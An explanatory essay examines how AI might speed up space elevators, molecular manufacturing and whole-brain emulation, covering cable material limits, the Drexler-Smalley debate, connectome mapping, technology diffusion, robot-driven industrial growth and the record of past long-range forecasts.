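A satellite 35,786 km above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays above the same point on the ground. Engineers could lower a cable from this height, called geostationary orbit, while extending a second length with a counterweight away from the Earth. Gravity would pull the lower part down and the Earth's rotation would throw the outer part outward, keeping the cable taut. The International Space Elevator Consortium (ISEC) promotes the idea. Its *Space Elevator Tether Materials* describes a ribbon 100,000 km long, a metre wide and about as thin as kitchen film. ISEC's *October 2026 Newsletter* (2026) describes a design in which a 20-tonne electric vehicle carries 14 tonnes of cargo to geostationary orbit in seven days.

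Each part of the cable below geostationary orbit has to support everything hanging beneath it, so the cable must get thicker with height. Consider a thin slice at a distance *r* from the Earth's centre. Gravity pulls each kilogram of it down with a force *GM*/*r*², where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the Earth's mass. The rotation pushes it outwards with a force *ω*²*r*, where *ω* is the rate of rotation. To carry the slice's remaining weight at the same stress as the rest of the cable, the cross-sectional area *A* has to grow like this:

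d*A*/*A* = (density / strength) × (*GM*/*r*² − *ω*²*r*) d*r*

At geostationary orbit the two forces cancel. Adding up the growth from the ground to that height gives:

area at geostationary orbit / area at the ground = exp(4.85 × 10⁷ × density / strength)

Density is in kilograms per cubic metre and strength in pascals. One gigapascal (GPa) is a billion pascals. The number 4.85 × 10⁷ is the energy, in joules, needed to lift one kilogram up the cable to geostationary orbit. Halving a material's strength squares the ratio, because the ratio is exponential. The last column of the table shows the ratio if engineers load the cable to only half its strength, as a modest safety margin.

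| Material | Strength ÷ density (million N·m/kg) | Area ratio | Area ratio at half load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel wire (5 GPa) | 0.63 | about 10³³ | over 10⁶⁶ |
| Kevlar (3.6 GPa) | 2.5 | about 270 million | about 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Strong nanotube fibre, kilometres long | 4.1 | about 140,000 | about 19 billion |
| Graphene made of many crystals (57 GPa) | 26 | 6.5 | 42 |
| Perfect graphene (130 GPa) | 59 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
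| Ideal carbon nanotube (130 GPa) | 100 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

If a steel space elevator cable had a cross-section of one square millimetre at the ground, its top would have to be several times wider than Neptune's orbit. The top of a Kevlar cable would be about 18 metres across. On the Moon, where gravity is weaker, existing fibres such as Kevlar may be strong enough.

### From a perfect crystal to a long cable

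Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Graphite is a stack of these sheets, and a carbon nanotube is one sheet rolled into a tube. Engineers have known for about 50 years that carbon could be strong enough for a space elevator. South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists say they have the key to building a space elevator* quotes Jerome Pearson, an early designer of the elevator, who wrote that perfect crystals of graphite could in theory meet the requirement. Since then, the difficulty has been making carbon that is both nearly perfect and very long.

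A single nanotube can withstand more than 100 GPa, but Physics Today's *Carbon nanotubes share the load* (2018) explains that large batches usually come out as a jumble of short, flawed tubes with a small fraction of that strength. A team at Tsinghua University in Beijing made bundles of up to 15 nearly flawless tubes. The bundles reached 80 GPa but were only a few centimetres long.

Long fibres are much weaker. *Carbon nanotube fibers with dynamic strength up to 14 GPa* attributes this to weak bonds between the tubes, poor alignment and gaps left by spinning. Its fibres withstood up to 14 GPa under a sudden impact but 8.2 GPa under a slow pull, which is closer to what an elevator cable must withstand for years. *Continuous carbon nanotube fiber with an extremely high average specific strength* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the long fibre in the table, whose properties stay uniform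 over kilometres.

A cable of this fibre just strong enough for one 20-tonne climber would weigh 48 grams a metre at the ground and about 6.5 tonnes a metre at geostationary orbit. The whole cable would weigh roughly 250 million tonnes, while rockets now lift a few thousand tonnes a year. If engineers could make the cable from graphene with a strength of 57 GPa, it would weigh about 4,000 tonnes, which a large launch programme could lift, or 40,000 tonnes if it were loaded to only half its strength.

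The strength of a cable depends on its weakest point, and a longer cable is more likely to have a bad flaw. A metre-wide layer of graphene 100,000 km long contains about 4 × 10²⁷ atoms. If only one atom in a trillion were missing, the layer would have about 4,000 trillion holes. The engineer Nicola Pugno used the statistics of defects to predict that a nanotube cable would be weaker than about 45 GPa. That would rule out designs that rely on perfect tubes, but a 45 GPa cable would still need an area ratio of only about 4. The larger gap is between 45 GPa and the 8 GPa of today's long fibres.

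ISEC now prefers graphene to nanotubes. Factories already make it in lengths of up to a kilometre, as a patchwork of small crystals. ISEC found published strengths from 35 to 110 GPa for this type of graphene but quotes a range of 57 to 110 GPa. These figures come from small samples and computer simulations, and atom-sized holes are very hard to find in a large sheet. Parolari (2026), in *Durante 60 años, el ascensor espacial tuvo un problema casi imposible*, notes that the graphene manufacturers can make by the kilometre is not yet good enough for a cable.

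A thick enough cable would also need thousands of layers, which cling to one another only weakly. ISEC calculates that the bond is about 35 times too weak to stop the layers slipping under a 20-tonne climber. It proposes pressing the layers together until some atoms form diamond-like bonds between them. Too many of these bonds could weaken the sheets, because each one disturbs the flat bonding that makes graphene strong. ISEC members wrote in 2023 that cable production could begin within five to ten years, which seems very optimistic because nobody has yet made even a short piece of finished cable.

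### What AI could do for the elevator

To build a space elevator cable, researchers still need a manufacturing process that produces nearly flawless carbon continuously and joins it without losing most of its strength. AI could help search for one by choosing temperatures, gases and catalysts for robots to test, much as self-driving laboratories already do with catalysts and crystals. It could also calculate which defects a cable could tolerate. But the speed of testing limits the search, and researchers can infer little about the worst flaw in a kilometre of graphene from a good result on a centimetre. They therefore also need an instrument that can find missing atoms in a moving sheet.

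After that, the problem is mostly construction. At the present speed of two metres a minute, a machine would need 95 years to make one full-length layer. ISEC expects the thickest part of the cable to have about 12,000 layers, so a factory would need either tens of thousands of machines or much faster ones.

Collisions with satellites and debris remain a problem. Almost every satellite below geostationary orbit repeatedly crosses the plane of the equator, so it would eventually hit a cable that didn't move. AI could predict close approaches and steer the cable or the satellites to avoid collisions. But radar can't track most fragments smaller than a few centimetres, so the cable would have to survive some holes and robots would have to repair it. In ISEC's *Newsletter 2026 Nov-Dec* (2026), the organisation's president expects AI to play a large part in the elevator's design, development and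 operation.

The elevator would also need enough customers to justify its cost. ISEC wants to move 170,000 tonnes a year to geostationary orbit and beyond, far more than anyone sends there now. Better AI would help rocket companies too, and cheaper rockets would weaken the case for an elevator. A rocket programme can also launch some payloads before it is finished, whereas an elevator couldn't lift anything from the ground until its cable reached that far.

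### Tiny machines that exist and factories that don't

Researchers already make small devices that people call nanorobots. A team at ETH Zurich used magnets to steer a drug-carrying gel capsule through the blood vessels of pigs. The capsule is about a million times as wide as a small molecule. In 2018 scientists in China and the United States described a tube of folded DNA that opened when it touched a protein in a tumour's blood vessels. The tube released a blood-clotting enzyme, which slowed tumour growth in mice. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, has reported on a molecular robot that can build four types of molecule.

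None of these devices can build a large object. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, counts DNA structures and carbon nanotubes as nanotechnology but not as atomically precise manufacturing, because nobody can program them to make products big enough to see. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularised the word nanotechnology in the 1980s, used it to mean this kind of programmable manufacturing. He now calls it molecular manufacturing to avoid confusion.

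Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* describes a desktop factory in which tiny arms bring reactive molecules together in exactly the right position to bond, a step Drexler calls mechanosynthesis. Larger arms join the resulting parts into bigger ones, until the product is large enough for a person to hold. An arm a million times shorter than another can complete a million times as many strokes per second with its tip moving at the same speed. An arm of ten million atoms that placed ten atoms per stroke, a million times a second, would process its own weight every second. A factory of such arms could therefore make another factory quickly, which is why Drexler expects the products to be cheap.

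Heat is one obstacle, because it makes the tip of an arm jitter. The typical distance is √(*kT*/*s*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is temperature and *s* is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre jitters by about 0.02 nanometres. Drexler's chemistry needs an accuracy of around 0.1 nanometres, and this arm would miss by more than that about once in a million strokes. A part that took a million strokes would have no misses about 37% of the time. Doubling the stiffness reduces the misses to a few in a trillion strokes. An arm 100 times softer, as a protein arm might be, would miss more often than not. By this calculation, a stiff enough arm can put a molecule in the right place, but the calculation doesn't cover whether the molecule will then react as intended.

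### The debate between Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought that many reactions would go wrong. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American* he raised two objections to machines that assemble objects atom by atom. An arm would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and the fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and fail to come off. Smalley's answer to when such machines would arrive was "never", as Drexler noted in an open letter in 2003.

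Drexler replied that his design has no such fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains their exchange of letters. Drexler pointed out that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, already make precise molecules without gripping every atom. The atoms in a reacting molecule are bonded to their neighbours, so an arm needs to position only the molecule.

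Smalley responded to the comparison with enzymes by arguing that enzymes work in water, so a machine that used them could not make steel, silicon or anything else that water would spoil. Drexler answered that a molecular factory would contain no enzymes. Its arms would prevent most unwanted reactions by bringing the reactants together and keeping other molecules away. He added that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without water.

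In his last letter, Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, because the intended one requires all their atoms to move in a particular way. He thought that probably very few reactions would work reliably.

Drexler made the stronger case about fingers and water. Some enzymes work in other solvents, and in a 2004 letter published by the Foresight Institute, Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to defend the claim that water is essential. Smalley's last objection is harder to dismiss, because only chemistry can determine how long the list is. Experiments have so far confirmed just a few simple cases. In 2003, for example, a group in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a cold surface and put one back.

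The physicist Richard Jones, who wrote the 2004 book *Soft Machines*, agreed that molecular machines are possible, since living cells are full of them, but thought Drexler had chosen a poor design. At that scale, molecules constantly jostle everything and surfaces stick together. Cells use soft proteins that rely on both effects, whereas Drexler's stiff machines would have to overcome them. Jones also doubted that very small diamond parts would keep their intended shapes, because atoms at a surface tend to rearrange themselves. And he asked how a factory that depends on a nearly perfect vacuum would take in raw materials without letting in stray molecules.

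*A Matter of Size*, a 2006 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, concluded that theorists could calculate how such systems might perform, but that nobody could reliably predict which reactions would work, how often they would fail, or how fast and efficient the factories would be. The committee recommended funding experiments to link the calculations to real systems. Drexler describes its recommendations as favourable, but the committee left open whether the factories would work.

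### Why AI has reopened Drexler's path

In 1981 Drexler proposed starting with proteins, which cells already build to exact specifications. If chemists could design new proteins, they could make molecular machines that hold reactive groups in place, then use those machines to make better ones. Protein design remained very difficult for about 40 years. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that AlphaFold and newer generative models have removed this obstacle. A generative model starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a plausible protein shape. Another program then chooses a chain of amino acids that should fold into that shape, and biologists can have bacteria make the protein within weeks.

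Chemists can also use other parts. Drexler (2015) lists small organic molecules, protein-like chains and pieces of DNA, along with ways to make them assemble themselves. A designed protein might hold two such pieces in position until they bonded into something stiffer than protein. This stiffer material could form the arms of a second machine, which could work without water, and repeating the process could eventually lead to the machines in *Nanosystems*.

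Drexler thinks the path to molecular manufacturing is still long, with several generations of materials and devices to come after proteins. He expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to determine how fast the field advances. That is plausible for the design work, but chemists would have to build and test each generation before using it to make the next. Nobody has yet completed the first step, which is to make a programmable protein machine that builds a part stiffer than itself. Drexler also considers molecular manufacturing less important than ordinary advances in robotics and automated research, which he expects to bring broadly similar benefits.

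Molecular manufacturing still lacks a large enough set of reactions that an arm can carry out reliably, and a first machine that can use them. This looks mainly like a search problem. A computer can calculate how a few dozen atoms will react, so AI could screen millions of combinations before a chemist tried any. Of the three goals, molecular manufacturing might therefore gain the most from abundant AI reasoning, unless Smalley was right and there are few such reactions to find. The DNA tube and the magnetic capsule, both medical nanorobots, use existing chemistry, so they may reach hospitals long before a molecular factory exists, if one ever does.

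### Scanning and tracing a brain

Researchers usually call mind uploading whole-brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which works through the same internal causes as the brain, from a simulation, which reproduces only the brain's output. A language model trained on someone's diary could write in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory not in the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or lack it.

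To scan a brain, researchers preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain. Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the connections between neurons, while people correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring map is called a connectome.

| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Progress |
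|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain | about 140,000 | over 50 million | complete map |
| One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | about 120,000 | 523 million | scanned and traced by software, partly corrected |
| One cubic millimetre of human cortex | about 16,000 | about 150 million | scanned, 104 neurons fully corrected |
| Whole mouse brain | about 70 million | about 100 billion | 0.2% mapped |
| Whole human brain | about 86 billion | 100 trillion or more | 0.00007% mapped |

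A bank of electron microscopes took about six months to photograph the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. At that speed, the same machines would need about 700,000 years for a human brain. To finish in ten years, researchers would need about 70,000 such banks. The images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill more than two billion one-terabyte drives, although recent compression methods can shrink such data by up to 128 times. Scanning a human brain therefore depends on building enough microscopes or inventing a much faster one. One candidate for a faster method, expansion microscopy, makes the tissue swell so that faster optical microscopes can see the details.

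AI has already made reconstruction much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost nearly 9,000-fold, to about a cent per neuron. The cost fell 165-fold over the past four decades, but the next fall could be much quicker because tracing is well suited to AI, as people can check the results against the images.

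### Computers are nearly big enough

Running a model is probably the easiest of the remaining steps. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each mouse neuron. At that rate, a model of a human brain would need 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes, the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of the AI chips the report considers. Large data centres contain far more. Human neurons have more synapses than mouse neurons, and moving signals between thousands of chips fast enough would be difficult, but neither problem seems to require a new scientific discovery.

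*One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (Dueweke, 2025) describes a supercomputer simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons. Scientists plan to use it to study diseases such as Alzheimer's. Its builders used general data about the types of cell in a mouse's cortex and how they usually connect, so it doesn't reproduce the cortex of any particular mouse.

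### Why a wiring map does not fix behaviour

The modelling stage turns the map into equations that describe how each neuron responds to its inputs. An ordinary connectome leaves out much of the information required for those equations. Suppose neurons A and B connect to each other. If each excites the other, a single signal can keep going round the loop, so the pair can store a memory. If B inhibits A, the signal soon dies out, even though the wiring is the same. The strength of each connection, the delay before a neuron fires and the way connections change with experience also affect what a brain does.

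The worm *C. elegans* shows how much these details matter. It has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring map for 40 years, but no model behaves like a real worm in every way. The best recent ones can crawl in a realistic zigzag towards a target. In 2023 researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and measured how others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring map did not predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. Zanichelli and colleagues cite work that identified 461 pairings between such chemicals and the receptors that detect them.

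Results in fruit flies are more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu, a co-author of the brain emulation report, and his colleagues published a model of nearly the whole fly brain. They treated every neuron as the same simple unit, set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and used its likely chemical signal to infer whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, the model activated the ones that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed. It also predicted which neurons take part in cleaning the antennae. Wiring alone evidently contains a lot of information about short, reflex-like actions. But the model doesn't learn, get hungry or control a body, and its success with reflexes is little evidence about whether a similar model would preserve memories.

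Researchers could fill in the missing details by recording every neuron in a living brain, but nobody has recorded even 90% of an animal's neurons at once. They have reached about 80% in young zebrafish, about half in the worm and roughly 1% in mice. Most of these recordings are too slow to catch every signal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent complete recordings of mammal brains for the foreseeable future.

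The missing discovery is therefore a rule that predicts a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules. With such a rule, researchers could build a working model from a preserved brain even if nobody had recorded its activity in life. The obstacle seems to be measurement. AI could probably learn the rule from enough examples, as AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes, but neuroscientists have recorded a brain in life and then mapped it after death in very few animals. They also need to stimulate neurons, because several different models often fit passive recordings equally well. They could do much of this work in flies, worms and fish.

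*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on LessWrong, treats scanning a brain and turning the scan into a working model as largely separate problems, so progress on one would not deliver the other. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* website, faithful models of brains with under a million neurons are increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". Both estimates assume that work on small animals will reveal which biological details matter. If the models turn out to need many more molecules, the later steps will take longer.

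An upload of a particular person would also be hard to check, because scanning destroys the brain, leaving no living original to compare with the finished model. A copy that spoke convincingly might be no better than the model trained on a diary. Relatives could test it by asking about events they remembered but had never written down. Philosophers disagree about whether even a perfect copy would be the same person.

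## From a working prototype to everyday use

Inventions have usually taken decades to spread from first use to common use, a process economists call diffusion. At that pace, a burst of AI inventions in the 2030s might not change daily life much before the 2060s. People who expect an industrial explosion think robots will build whatever AI designs, which would cut the delay to a few years.

### How long past inventions took

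*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extends the work to 31 technologies and finds that the lag fell from 50 years for those invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Some of that fall may be due to limits in the data, since nobody can yet observe a 40-year lag for something invented in 2005. These lags also measure only the time until a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most people there use it.

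Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, found that 13 innovations, including cars and cash machines, took between 20 and almost 70 years to go from invention to widespread commercial use. Estimates that start from a prototype are not much shorter. In 2020 the International Energy Agency expected new energy technologies such as long-haul electric lorries to take between 18 and more than 100 years to go from a first prototype to 1% of the market in the leading country, according to Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020).

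The causes of delay differ from one technology to another:

| Technology | Early success | Wide use | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in American factories | 1883, first factory use | 1919, just over half of factory power | Old factories still worked, and electricity was expensive |
| Silicon solar cells | 1954, first practical cell | about 2015, 1% of the world's electricity | High price |
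| mRNA vaccines | 1990, injected mRNA made proteins in mice | 2021, billions of doses | Inflammation, and the difficulty of getting mRNA into cells |

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors usually replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a Connecticut mill where one motor drove 1,200 looms. The big gains came later, when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, house them in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one section without stopping the others.

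Around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that replacing a working factory was rarely profitable, and that electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. Motors' share reached nearly 80% in 1929, and manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s after three decades of growth below 1%. An AI system could perhaps have designed the better factory in 1890, but it would still rarely have been profitable for owners to replace the ones they had.

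Most of the delay with mRNA vaccines came before there was a product to sell. Researchers did not find a chemical change that stopped mRNA from causing severe inflammation until 2005, and they had to develop tiny fatty particles to carry it into cells. Once the vaccines had passed their trials, companies made billions of doses within about a year. Faster research could have saved much more time on mRNA vaccines than on factory motors.

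### Four stages with separate speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor use factory electrification as a precedent in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if AI itself improves very quickly. They divide the process into stages, each with its own speed limit:

- Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides, lists herding, the tendency of researchers to crowd into the same ideas, among the limits.
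- Innovation turns methods into products that people can rely on. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could safely expand each round of road testing only a little beyond the last.
- Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.
- Diffusion is the wider spread, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work.

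Their argument is about AI, but the later stages apply equally to a machine or medicine that AI invents. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, yet almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. Removing some barriers also requires collective action. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising it.

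According to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast doesn't depend on AI progress stalling, so the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 don't refute it. Adoption figures test it more directly. Generative AI reached about 53% of people within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that such figures count everyone who uses AI, however little. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* that computers took 15 years to have a clear effect on economic data. AI also had an advantage that a new machine would lack, because most of its users already owned a phone or computer to run it on.

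A weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's account is that it assumes people do most of the adapting. If AI could reorganise a company, train its staff and write its safety documents, adoption might speed up too. In a footnote to the guide, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

### Robots that build robots

Companies today have little reason to build twice as many factories, because they couldn't find workers for them. In an industrial explosion, robots would fill those jobs, so the number of people would no longer limit output. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast such an economy could grow. He starts with US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Steelmakers need electricity, for example, and power companies need turbines made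 of steel. He then replaces the workers with robots and computer chips and calculates how fast all the necessary industries could expand together.

He finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half the output instead of reinvesting it, doubling would take 20 months. Without fossil fuels it would take closer to two years. Small differences in doubling time have huge effects over a decade:

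| Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 year | about 1,000-fold |
| 20 months | 64-fold |
| 2 years | 32-fold |
| 5 years | fourfold |
| 23 years (growth of 3% a year) | 1.3-fold |

This difference would be decisive for some science-fiction technologies. Scanning a human brain in ten years would take about 70,000 banks of electron microscopes. If the world had 70 banks, a 1,000-fold expansion would be enough, while a fourfold expansion would provide only 280. For a space elevator, the cable's material matters more than launch capacity. Today's rockets launch about 3,000 tonnes a year and would need roughly 80,000 years to launch a cable made of the best long nanotube fibre. A launch industry 1,000 times larger would still need 80 years. Today's rockets could launch a graphene cable in less than two years, if anyone could make one.

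Binder doesn't expect yearly doubling from the start, because the first robots and machine tools would be scarce. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If the whole economy followed that path and then doubled every year, it would grow 64-fold in the first decade, compared with roughly 1,000-fold if it doubled every year from the start. That would still be far faster than any economy has ever grown.

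Some researchers consider even faster growth possible. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week, with molecular manufacturing as the last of three phases. Growth that fast could last only briefly, because one kilogram of machinery that doubled every week would, within a year, outweigh everything people have ever built (about a trillion tonnes).

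Binder argues that if some jobs prove hard to automate, people freed from other work could do them. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that people could retrain and move to where they were needed. His largest assumption, which the whole calculation starts from, is that AI can do any human job. He says current systems are not close to that.

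### The state of robotics in 2026

Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a very small base. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. But most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, and customers buy them mainly for research and marketing. Robotic arms, which car and electronics factories already use, are better evidence of industrial demand. Companies made about 570,000 arms in 2025, and output was doubling only every eight years.

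Better software could change this suddenly. Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also control machinery. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. An owner would then have a strong reason to replace a working system early, unlike the factory owners of 1900. The calculation leaves out maintenance, supervision and mistakes, but many companies would buy a robot even if it took two years to pay for itself.

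Buyers of humanoid robots might have to wait for delivery. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. Each humanoid also needs 20 to 40 precision gear units called reducers, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world's entire current supply of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Denain and Rivière think that if robots became very useful and demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Ten million robots working day and night at human speed would do the work of about 42 million people, or roughly 1% of the world's workforce. The production estimate assumes that people manage the expansion and that robots don't yet help much to build more robots. It suggests that an industrial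 explosion would need several years of preparation even after the software was ready.

### Learning curves

Mass-produced goods tend to get cheaper by a similar percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Engineers call this pattern a learning curve. If each doubling cuts the price by a share *L*, then after *n* doublings:

price = starting price × (1 − *L*)^*n*

Solar panels are the best-known example. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that their price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. The price therefore fell by roughly 27% with each of about 17 doublings in capacity. Early panels were too expensive for most uses, but satellites needed them, and governments later subsidised them for homes and power stations. Each new group of buyers paid for larger factories and gave engineers more practice. Increased production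 may not have caused the whole fall, because research also made panels cheaper and lower prices increased sales.

Huge one-off projects gain much less. If space elevators had the same learning curve as solar panels, the second would cost 27% less than the first, but a 200-fold fall in cost would require building about 100,000. Large projects also tend to differ from one site to the next, so builders face new problems each time. American nuclear plants became more expensive in the 1970s as companies built more of them, partly because designs varied and safety rules changed during construction. France built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs, and Gross and colleagues mention its nuclear expansion as an example of a fast energy transition.

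Manufacturers can sometimes break a large project into repeated parts and get better at making them. They would get plenty of practice making an elevator cable with thousands of graphene layers, and fusion companies could learn by making many identical magnets. Humanoid robots should get cheaper too, but perhaps more slowly than solar panels did, because manufacturers already make many of the robots' parts, such as cameras and bearings, by the billion.

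### How far rules can bend

Governments can greatly speed up production and approval when they think the need is urgent. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, when it doubled about every eight months. Synthetic rubber production grew even faster, though Denain and Rivière note that building the industry from almost nothing still took four years. These rates exceed Binder's estimate for a whole automated economy, but they applied to only a few products. Governments achieved them by taking car factories and other resources from the rest of the economy, so the whole economy couldn't grow this way.

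Regulators can move quickly too, as they did with the COVID-19 vaccines. Companies still tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers, but they overlapped stages that normally follow one another, and governments paid for factories before the results were in. Most of the savings came from cutting the time developers usually spend waiting for money, decisions and patients. If AI designed many promising drugs, they might justify similar treatment, but regulators would have to give it to hundreds of drugs at once, without an emergency to help them persuade the public, and many people refused a free vaccine even during the pandemic.

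Narayanan and Kapoor think safety rules will and should keep adoption slow where mistakes are costly. They cite software for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Binder replies that regulation can delay an industrial explosion but not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon become much richer than its neighbours. His argument is convincing for goods that one country can make and others import. It is weaker for technologies that need permission wherever people use them, such as medical treatments, or agreement between countries, such as a cable that crosses the paths of other nations' satellites.

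### Which technologies would spread fastest

An invention would probably spread fastest if factories could mass-produce it, people could use it with equipment they already had, and buyers could easily see its benefits. A 2015 review by the UK Energy Research Centre partly supports this. Innovations that replaced existing products took an average of 29 years to reach wide use, compared with 42 for those that needed new markets, according to Business Standard (2017).

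| Technology, once it works | What would help it spread | What would slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| A pill that slows ageing | Existing drug factories, doctors and pharmacies | Approval, and benefits that take years to appear |
| Medical nanorobots | Small size, existing hospitals | Approval for each use, training for doctors |
| General-purpose robots | Mass production, quick savings for owners | Parts, new factories, safety around people |
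| Fusion power | Existing electricity grids | Large plants, local consent, cheaper rivals |
| Whole-brain emulation | Software that anyone can copy | A new scan for each person, unsettled laws |
| A space elevator | Cheap launches once it is running | One vast project with no income until it is finished |

A pill could go from approval to hundreds of millions of users within a few years if it were cheap to make. Robots might spread as quickly in warehouses and factories, where owners control the surroundings, but more slowly in homes, where a falling robot could injure a child. Fusion plants and space elevators would take many years to build unless robots had already made construction much faster.

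## How past long-range technology forecasts turned out

People have been predicting technologies decades ahead for well over a century, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Researchers who check old forecasts often find that between a third and a half came true, and that forecasts about computing did much better than those about energy, space or medicine. But success rates range from 14% to 76% across studies, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a success.

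### Two lists from the 1960s

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, and 3 one that might still happen. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 were.

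The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the spread of computers through business, and satellites that broadcast directly to homes. Two of the four worst were about human hibernation, and another was about using nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the predictions. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected at least 90% to come true, though he admits that the wording allows a milder reading. One way to judge such confident forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If Kahn and Wiener gave every forecast a probability of 92.5% and 45% came true, their score was 0.45 × 0.075² + 0.55 × 0.925², or about 0.47.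 A perfect score is 0, and giving every forecast 50% would have scored 0.25.

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a survey of 82 experts by the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US military. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, and each answered four questionnaires about two months apart. For each technology, the organisers worked out the year by which each respondent gave it an even chance of happening. Between rounds, respondents saw a summary of the group's answers and some of the reasons for them, and could change their own answers. This method, called the Delphi technique, lets a group reach a considered opinion without a meeting that one persuasive person might dominate.

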